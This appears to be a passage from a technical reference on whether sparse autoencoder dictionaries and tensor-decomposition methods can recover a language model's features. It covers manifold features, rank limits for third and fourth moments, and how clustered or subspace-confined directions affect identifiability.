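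SAEs describe these shapes inefficiently. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on the same layer, with dictionaries 8 and 16 times the width, and counted how many latents it took to reconstruct each manifold. Ideally, an SAE would need only as many latents as the manifold spans dimensions, and the same few would be active everywhere on it. But adding latents kept improving the reconstruction well beyond that number, because different latents covered overlapping stretches of the manifold. For calendar years, most SAEs learned some latents for the decade and others for the last digit, which became active once every ten years.

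Cosines between feature directions can fail to reveal this structure at all. For colours, days and temperature, Bhalla and colleagues took the three latents that best described each manifold and tested which statistics would sort the nine latents into the right groups. Statistics on which latents tend to be active together, or tend not to be, sorted them correctly, but the cosines between their directions did not. Nine latents are a small sample, but the result makes sense because latents that jointly span a subspace can be perpendicular to each other, and latents for distant parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. The cosines in a dictionary could therefore look random even if most of its latents represent pieces of manifolds.

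If an SAE can use many latents to represent one curved feature, or manifold, a dictionary of 34 million latents may also describe far fewer features. Michaud and colleagues worked out when this would happen. They assumed that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss remaining on a manifold after it receives $n$ latents is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. An SAE with $N$ latents then divides them among the features to minimise the total loss.

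If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\alpha$ is larger, an SAE does better by describing common manifolds more finely than by finding rare features, and the number found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold, but it used up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million of them found only 3 million features. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$ for every feature, 34 million latents would find about 190,000 features. This reference calculated that estimate by substituting these values into the formula, leaving out constants.

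The value $\beta = 0.05$ comes from SAEs that Michaud and colleagues trained on points spread over the surfaces of spheres with about six to eight dimensions. For some of those spheres, the loss had not levelled off even with 10,000 latents. However, all points on a sphere are the same distance from the centre, whereas real features vary in strength. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance vary, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They consider this the strongest argument that real SAEs do not waste latents on manifolds.

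Their estimate of $\alpha$ is less convincing. They measured how quickly activation frequencies fall between the 100th and the 10,000th most active latent in two Gemma Scope SAEs, found slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and suggested that $\alpha$ is about 0.5 to 0.7. But they define the slope as $-(1+\alpha)$, which would put $\alpha$ between about −0.43 and −0.26. The SAEs would then be in the regime where the number of features grows as fast as the number of latents. However, the frequencies of rarer latents may fall more steeply, and latent frequencies need not match feature frequencies.

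The nearest-neighbour cosines in Gemma Scope provide a partial check. If thousands of latents covered one low-dimensional manifold, many would have a neighbour at a cosine close to 1, but such close neighbours are rare there. This rules out very fine coverage of curves but allows plenty of coarser coverage. By this reference's calculation, it takes 26 latents spaced evenly around a circle to bring neighbours to a cosine of 0.97. In an eight-dimensional subspace, even 10,000 random directions typically have a nearest neighbour at only 0.94. It is still unknown whether real SAEs devote a large share of their latents to manifolds, and Michaud and colleagues also leave the question open.

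## Do the barriers still apply when the directions are not random?

The lower bound at $d^{3/2}$ and the algorithms that reach it both assume random directions. If the directions are structured, as in a dictionary full of clusters and curves, no theorem shows that efficient algorithms can reach $d^{3/2}$ or that they must stop there.

The lower bound still limits general-purpose algorithms. An algorithm that works for all directions outside a set of measure zero also works for Gaussian random ones, so it cannot succeed at ranks where random directions become hard to recover. But an algorithm designed for one structure doesn't have to handle random directions, so it could in principle recover more directions.

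Tensor decomposition is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm that worked for every tensor would also give fast algorithms for many other problems that researchers believe are intractable. Wein points out that such hardness results concern worst-case tensors and do not imply that random ones are hard to decompose. They also do not imply that tensors built from a language model's features are hard.

The $d^{3/2}$ algorithms can be expected to fail on clusters because, as Kothari and colleagues explain, they rely on the polynomial $T(x,x,x) = \sum_j \langle a_j, x\rangle^3$ having its peaks near the unknown directions. Consider 36 equally weighted features with a cosine of 0.28 between every pair, like the cluster of historical disasters that He and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B. By this reference's own calculation, which ignores all other features, the polynomial equals $1 + 35 \times 0.28^3 \approx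 1.8$ at each feature. At the average of the 36 directions, which has a cosine of 0.55 with each of them, it equals $36 \times 0.55^3 \approx 5.9$. The peak is therefore in the middle of the cluster, 57 degrees from every feature.

Power iteration has the same problem. If it starts exactly at one of the 36 features, a single step moves it 36 degrees away with third moments and 17 degrees with fourth moments. In both cases, it then drifts to the middle of the cluster. The test proposed earlier, which checks whether power iteration leaves a latent's direction unchanged, could therefore reject true features in a tight cluster.

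Whitening would completely separate the features in the cluster if the dictionary contained no others. In a dictionary of 262,144 features at width 4,096, however, the other features contribute so much variance in every direction that whitening lowers the cosines within the cluster only from 0.28 to 0.25.

### Third moments of generic directions

Theorems that don't assume random directions usually assume generic ones, which need not be nearly perpendicular. At order 3, these theorems cover few directions. Jennrich's algorithm handles at most $d$, and exceeding that limit was an open problem for years. Koiran and Oliveira (2025), in *Tensor decomposition beyond uniqueness, with an application to the minrank problem*, credit Koiran with the first efficient algorithm for generic overcomplete tensors of order 3. It handles up to $4d/3$ directions, and Kothari and colleagues raised this to $(2-\epsilon)d$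 for any fixed $\epsilon > 0$.

Their method arranges the tensor's entries in a matrix, called a flattening, whose rank reveals the number of terms. The simplest flattening is one $d \times d$ slice of the tensor. Each term adds 1 to its rank, so there is room for only $d$ terms. In 1983 Strassen found a $3d \times 3d$ matrix in which each term adds 2 to the rank, which makes room for $3d/2$. Kothari and colleagues use a family of larger matrices, the Koszul–Young flattenings. For any whole number $p$, the matrix has $\binom{2p+1}{p}d$ rows and each term adds $\binom{2p}{p}$ to its rank, so there is room for

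$$\frac{\binom{2p+1}{p}}{\binom{2p}{p}}\, d = \frac{2p+1}{p+1}\, d$$

terms. This is $1.5d$ for $p=1$ and $1.91d$ for $p=10$, and it never quite reaches $2d$.

The matrices quickly become very large. At width 4,096, the explicit form of the theorem covers at most 4,913 directions, about $1.2d$, and needs a matrix with 199 million rows (this reference's own calculation). The theorem also assumes an exact tensor and exact arithmetic. Kothari and colleagues leave noise to future work and list symmetric tensors as an open problem. Moment tensors are always noisy and symmetric, so the theorem does not yet apply to them.

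Kothari and colleagues also prove that a better flattening of the same kind would not help much. No Koszul–Young flattening can handle rank above $2d$ for a tensor with three sides of length $d$. The limit is $6d+2$ if the matrix entries can be any linear combinations of the tensor's entries, and $64D^2d$ if they can be polynomials of degree $D$, which is still linear in $d$ for fixed $D$.

These results suggest that generic directions are fundamentally harder than random ones at order 3, but they don't prove it. They rule out only flattenings in which every term adds its full share to the rank, and a matrix could conceivably reveal the number of terms in some other way. The constants also matter at real widths. At width 4,096, $\sqrt d$ is 64, so the limit for polynomials of degree 2 is $256d$, or about a million. That is four times $d^{3/2}$, so the theorem doesn't rule out reaching $d^{3/2}$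 with degree-2 flattenings at this width (this reference's own comparison).

The algorithms for random directions also build matrices from products of tensor entries, but they work for up to $d^{3/2}$ directions because they don't rely on exact ranks. The unwanted part of their matrix can have a very high rank as long as its norm is small. The norm is small for random directions because they are nearly perpendicular to each other, but generic directions need not be, so the norm may be large.

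By contrast, the uniqueness limit of about $d^2/6$ holds for generic directions. At width 4,096, this limit is more than 300 times the number of directions that any efficient method has been proven to recover.

### Fourth moments of generic directions

Dropping the randomness assumption makes much less difference at order 4, where efficient algorithms recover a constant times $d^2$ generic directions. Kothari and colleagues note that this matches the lower bound for random directions, so generic directions are no harder to recover than random ones at this order, up to a constant factor.

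The algorithms start from the $d^2 \times d^2$ arrangement of the tensor,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{r} (a_j \otimes a_j)(a_j \otimes a_j)^\top .$$

The columns of this matrix span the same space as the vectors $a_j \otimes a_j$. The space alone does not determine these vectors, because many other sets of vectors also span it. This is the rotation problem again, in $d^2$ dimensions. But when vectors of length $d^2$ are rewritten as $d \times d$ matrices, each $a_j \otimes a_j$ becomes $a_j a_j^\top$, which has rank one, while a linear combination of several of these matrices normally has a higher rank. So the task is to find the rank-one matrices in a known space.

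*Improving the Threshold for Finding Rank-1 Matrices in a Subspace* (Dastidar, Weicht and Wein, 2025) analyses an algorithm for this task that Johnston, Lovitz and Vijayaraghavan published in 2023. A matrix has rank one if $ps - qt = 0$ for every four entries $p, q, t, s$ at the corners of a rectangle. Any matrix in the space is a combination of $r$ known basis matrices, so these conditions are quadratic equations in $r$ unknown coefficients. Quadratic equations are hard to solve in general, so the algorithm treats every product of two coefficients as a separate unknown, which makes the equations linear.

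The number of equations then determines how many directions the algorithm can handle. There are $r(r+1)/2$ products of coefficients, and for symmetric matrices Dastidar and colleagues count $d^2(d^2-1)/12$ independent equations. The true features account for an $r$-dimensional set of solutions, so the equations must eliminate everything else. They can do this only if

$$\frac{r(r+1)}{2} - r \;\le\; \frac{d^2(d^2-1)}{12}, \qquad\text{or roughly}\qquad r \le \frac{d^2}{\sqrt 6} \approx 0.41\,d^2 .$$

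The algorithm must fail above this rank. Dastidar and colleagues conjecture that it succeeds for generic directions at every rank up to this limit, but they have proved this only for widths up to 21. The best bound proven for all widths is $d(d-1)/6$, less than half the conjectured limit. In their experiments, the algorithm recovered the directions almost exactly below the conjectured limit, but one step above it, the worst-matched direction was always off by at least 23 degrees.

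At width 4,096, an efficient algorithm can provably recover 2,795,520 generic directions from exact fourth moments. This is almost the same as the uniqueness limit for third moments, from which no algorithm can recover more than 2,798,251 directions.

Hopkins, Schramm and Shi (2022), in *A Robust Spectral Algorithm for Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition*, use the same starting space differently. They consider all sums of the form $\sum_j a_j \otimes a_j \otimes c_j$, where the $c_j$ can be any vectors, and keep only those that don't change when the three positions are swapped. Swapping the last two positions gives $\sum_j a_j \otimes c_j \otimes a_j$, and subtracting this from the original gives

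$$\sum_j a_j \otimes (a_j \otimes c_j - c_j \otimes a_j) = 0 .$$

If $c_j$ is a multiple of $a_j$, its term vanishes. For generic directions, the remaining terms cannot cancel one another as long as $r$ is small enough compared with $d^2$, so every $c_j$ must be a multiple of $a_j$. The algorithm has then found the space spanned by the vectors $a_j \otimes a_j \otimes a_j$ without measuring sixth moments. From this space it builds an order-3 tensor with perpendicular components in $d^2$ dimensions and applies a version of Jennrich's algorithm to it.

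This method can handle at most $d(d+1)/3$ directions, by a count like the one above (this reference's own calculation). That is somewhat below the conjectured limit of the other algorithm. Its running time is about $r^2d^3$, which for 2.8 million directions at width 4,096 comes to $5 \times 10^{23}$ operations, nearly twice the usual estimate for training GPT-3. This figure leaves out logarithmic factors and any extra time needed when the directions are badly spread.

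### How much error the fourth-moment algorithms tolerate

Generic directions can still be so close to an excluded case that a small error in the tensor ruins the result. The useful theorems therefore include a measure of how far the directions are from the nearest excluded case.

The guarantee of Hopkins and colleagues depends on two such measures. One is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue $\sigma$ of the $d^2 \times d^2$ matrix, which is small if some $a_j \otimes a_j$ is nearly a combination of the others. The other, $\kappa$, is small if terms in the subtraction step nearly cancel. The tolerable error is proportional to $\sigma^2\kappa^2$, so if either measure is ten times smaller, the tensor must be a hundred times more accurate. Their simulations suggest that $\kappa$ does not shrink as the width grows when the directions are random.

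The guaranteed accuracy of the recovered directions also improves slowly as the error in the tensor shrinks. When $\sigma$ and the other quantities are well behaved, one minus the cosine between a recovered direction and the true one is at most about $(\varepsilon/\kappa^2)^{1/8}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tensor error up to a logarithmic factor. Because of the eighth root, guaranteeing a cosine of 0.9 would require $\varepsilon/\kappa^2$ to be about $10^{-8}$ (this reference's own calculation, ignoring constants). The algorithm may do much better in practice.

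In smoothed analysis, one starts from arbitrary directions, however unfavourable, and perturbs each by a small random amount to see how often badly conditioned cases arise. According to Ma and colleagues, Bhaskara and colleagues showed in 2014 that fifth moments then suffice for up to $d^2/2$ directions. Ma and colleagues obtained their $d^2/10$ result from fourth moments in the same setting. They left open whether third moments suffice even for $d^{1.01}$ directions.

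This setting is arguably closer to a trained network than exact structure is, since training starts from random weights and rarely produces perfect symmetry. But the guarantee only says that the tolerable error shrinks no faster than some power of the width, without giving the power. If it shrank like $1/d^3$, the tensor at width 4,096 would have to be accurate to one part in 69 billion. By the earlier heuristic for sampling error, that would take about $10^{29}$ tokens. (The power of 3 is this reference's own illustration, and the true one may be smaller or larger.)

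### Would these algorithms cover 34 million features?

The next table compares the rank limits with the 34 million latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, at two plausible widths. The substitutions are original to this report.

| Moments and directions | Limit | Width 8,192 | Width 12,288 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, generic, Jennrich's algorithm | $d$ | 8,192 | 12,288 |
| Third, generic, Koszul–Young | just below $2d$ | 16,384 | 24,576 |
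| Third, random | $d^{3/2}$ | 741,455 | 1,362,140 |
| Fourth, smoothed, with some error | $d^2/10$ | 6.7 million | 15.1 million |
| Fourth, generic, exact tensor | $d(d-1)/6$ | 11.2 million | 25.2 million |
| Fourth, generic, conjectured | $d^2/\sqrt6$ | 27.4 million | 61.6 million |

The dictionary is larger than every proven limit allows at both widths. At width 8,192, it has more than 2,000 times as many latents as the generic third-moment method could recover. Only the conjectured fourth-moment limit would allow a dictionary this large, and only if Sonnet is wider than about 9,070.

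Counting only the 12 million live latents matters more for fourth moments than for third moments. They would fit within the proven fourth-moment limit for an exact tensor if Sonnet's width is above about 8,500, and within the proven limit with error, $d^2/10$, if it is above about 11,000. So, unlike for third moments, whether the latents fit depends on the constants in the limits and on Sonnet's unpublished width, even if its features are far from random.

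### Two features that point in nearly the same direction

The following example, constructed for this reference, suggests that similar features make decomposition harder, even though similar directions take less information to describe.

Take two equally weighted features with directions $u$ and $v$ of length 1 and a cosine of 0.9, an angle of about 26 degrees. Let $m$ be the direction halfway between them, and let $n$ be the perpendicular direction in the same plane. Each feature is mostly $m$, plus or minus a small multiple of $n$:

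$$u = 0.975\,m + 0.224\,n, \qquad v = 0.975\,m - 0.224\,n .$$

In $u^{\otimes 3} + v^{\otimes 3}$, every term with an odd number of $n$'s cancels, leaving $1.85\, m^{\otimes 3}$ plus three terms with one $m$ and two $n$'s, each with coefficient 0.097. Those three terms have a combined length of $0.097 \times \sqrt3 \approx 0.17$, compared with 1.86 for the whole tensor. A single merged feature along $m$ would therefore reproduce the tensor with an error of 9% of its length.

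The difference grows with the order of the moments but shrinks quickly as the features approach each other.

| Cosine between the features | Left over at order 3 | Left over at order 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 13% |
| 0.97 | 2.6% | 3.7% |

An algorithm has to detect this remainder to tell two features from one. The remainder has length 0.17, compared with 1 for a single feature's term, so the noise must be about six times lower. If we treat the remainder like an ordinary signal in the earlier heuristics, separating the pair takes about 35 times as many tokens as finding an isolated feature of the same frequency. In a perfect tensor at width 4,096, the other features would hide the remainder once there were more than about 7,500 of them, instead of 262,144.

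When two equally weighted features have a cosine above one third, the polynomial $T(x,x,x)$ has a single peak, at $m$, so its peaks don't show that there are two features. High cosines also reduce the error that fourth-order algorithms can tolerate. For a cosine of 0.9, the smallest eigenvalue $\sigma$ of the pair is $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$, which reduces the tolerable error in the guarantee of Hopkins and colleagues by a factor of about 28.

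Higher moments eventually separate the two features, because the cosine between $u^{\otimes k}$ and $v^{\otimes k}$ is $0.9^k$, which shrinks as $k$ grows. Ma and colleagues prove a result of this type for any directions whose cosines stay below some bound $\rho$, without assuming the directions are random. They also cite an earlier algorithm that needs moments of order about $\ln r/\ln(1/\rho)$, where $r$ is the number of features. Substituting 34 million features gives order 164 for $\rho = 0.9$ and still order 14 for $\rho = 0.28$ (this reference's own calculation). A tensor of order 14 at width 4,096 would have about $10^{50}$ entries.

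This example may apply to few features in practice, since Michaud and colleagues found few nearly parallel latents in Gemma Scope. Merging two features with a cosine of 0.9 would also do little harm for some purposes. But a dictionary containing both features could not be checked against third moments at any realistic noise level.

### Features confined to subspaces

Another intuition is that grouping should help because it splits one large problem into several small ones. Suppose that the activation space consists of $B$ perpendicular subspaces of equal dimension, and that each feature has a random direction within one of them. Each subspace then has dimension $d/B$, and third moments can efficiently recover about $(d/B)^{3/2}$ features in it. The total is

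$$B \left(\frac{d}{B}\right)^{3/2} = \frac{d^{3/2}}{\sqrt B},$$

which is lower than $d^{3/2}$. The next table applies this calculation to a width of 4,096 and does the same for the other limits. All the figures are this reference's own, and the efficient limits leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Subspaces | Dimension of each | Third moments, efficient | Third moments, uniqueness | Fourth moments, efficient |
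|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 262,144 | 2,798,251 | 16,777,216 |
| 16 | 256 | 65,536 | 176,816 | 1,048,576 |
| 64 | 64 | 32,768 | 45,760 | 262,144 |

The limits fall because features within a subspace interfere more, with a typical cosine of $\sqrt{B/d}$ instead of $1/\sqrt d$. Features in different subspaces don't interfere at all, but this does not offset the increase within each subspace. The average squared cosine over all pairs is still $1/d$, as for random directions, so the average overlap in a dictionary would not show that the limits are lower.

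The fall in the uniqueness limit is the most serious, because no algorithm can get around it. If the features in one subspace have a second decomposition of the same length, so does the whole tensor. The limit therefore applies to every subspace separately, even when the others are far below their limits.

The limit from counting unknowns is especially strict for features that fill curves and surfaces. In a subspace with $k$ dimensions, it allows at most $(k+1)(k+2)/6$ directions from third moments and $(k+1)(k+2)(k+3)/24$ from fourth moments, or 15 and 41 when $k = 8$. An SAE that covered an eight-dimensional manifold with thousands of latents could therefore not be checked against either decomposition. Seven days of the week arranged on a perfect circle would not have a unique decomposition from fourth moments, because in a plane these have only five distinct entries, while seven directions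 have 14 unknown coordinates. If the days deviate slightly from the plane, the decomposition can become unique, but recovering it would depend on those small deviations.

### Structure that could help

Structure in the directions lowers the rank limits when the algorithm has to discover that structure, but could raise them when the algorithm is given it as extra information. The proposals below are original to this report and assume exact tensors unless stated otherwise.

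If the subspaces are known in advance, one can project the activations onto each subspace and analyse it separately. The projection removes all features in the other subspaces, including any that co-occur with the features of interest. It also makes higher moments feasible. In a subspace of 64 dimensions, a seventh-order tensor has 1.2 billion distinct entries and takes 4.8 GB. One can arrange it so that every feature appears as $a_j \otimes a_j \otimes a_j$, and up to 45,760 such vectors can be linearly independent. Jennrich's algorithm could then recover that many features per subspace, or 2.9 million across 64 subspaces at width 4,096. The obstacle would be getting enough data, since seventh-order statistics are extremely sensitive to a few large activations.

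Known groups of tokens could help even more than known groups of features. Suppose that the text divides into $L$ contexts, such as languages, subjects or document types. The features point in the same directions everywhere, but some are more common in one context than in another. If we compute a third-moment tensor for each context and stack them, we get

$$\sum_j w_j \otimes w_j \otimes w_j \otimes k_j ,$$

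where $k_j$ lists the weights of feature $j$ in the $L$ contexts. The result behaves like an order-4 tensor whose last index runs over contexts. The search for rank-one matrices works on it for generic directions and weights, provided that $r$ is at most $dL$ and at most $d(d-1)/6$. At width 8,192, 1,366 contexts would be enough to raise the proven limit from less than $2d$ to 11.2 million, without any fourth moments.

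If the features' variances differ between two contexts, even covariance matrices would be enough to find up to $d$ directions, because the two covariances give Jennrich's algorithm the two matrices it needs.

Real contexts would probably help less than this calculation suggests. Each one contains fewer tokens, and features of related concepts may rise and fall in frequency together from one context to another, which would make their weights nearly proportional. The features would also have to be independent within each context, which is more plausible than independence across all text because a shared subject is one reason features co-occur.

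Knowing the hierarchy would mostly help with interpretation. Someone who knew that labradors are dogs could subtract the "dog" direction from the combined dog-and-labrador direction in the tensor, after matching their lengths, to get the labrador direction. This would not increase the number of terms an algorithm can recover.

Noise would be less of a problem if the directions within each group were perpendicular. Ma and colleagues prove that, in the perpendicular case, the squared error in the recovered directions is at most a constant times the error in the tensor, measured as a $d \times d^2$ matrix. Unlike in the smoothed case, the constant does not grow with the width. Applying this bound would require isolating a group, for instance by subtracting the tensors of two contexts that differ only in how common that group's features are. A group can contain at most $d$ perpendicular directions,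 so 34 million features at width 8,192 would require at least 4,096 groups.

### What an SAE does differently

An SAE receives individual activations, whereas the methods above receive only averages, which mix tokens with different active features. Many tokens with the same few active features are enough to find the subspace that those features span. If two such subspaces share one feature, they normally intersect only along its direction, so the intersection gives that direction. This argument sets no limit at $d^{3/2}$ or $d^2$, so a dictionary larger than these sizes can be correct, although its size does not show that it is.

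If every small set of dictionary directions is nearly perpendicular, an activation has only one sparse description in that dictionary. Nelson and colleagues build on this classical result about sparse codes, but require near-perpendicularity only for combinations of directions that occur in the data. They prove that the active latents and their coefficients are then nearly determined. Two features with a cosine of 0.9 would badly violate this condition, so nearly parallel features are a problem for SAEs too.

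Their definition of identifiability is about agreement between training runs, which is necessary but not sufficient for finding the true features. Ma and colleagues prove that a true dictionary can be recovered from sparse samples, without requiring independent coefficients. However, their algorithm uses high-order moments rather than SAE training, and it runs in polynomial time only if the overcompleteness, the number of features per dimension, stays below a constant. A dictionary of 34 million features at width 8,192 would have about 4,100 features per dimension.
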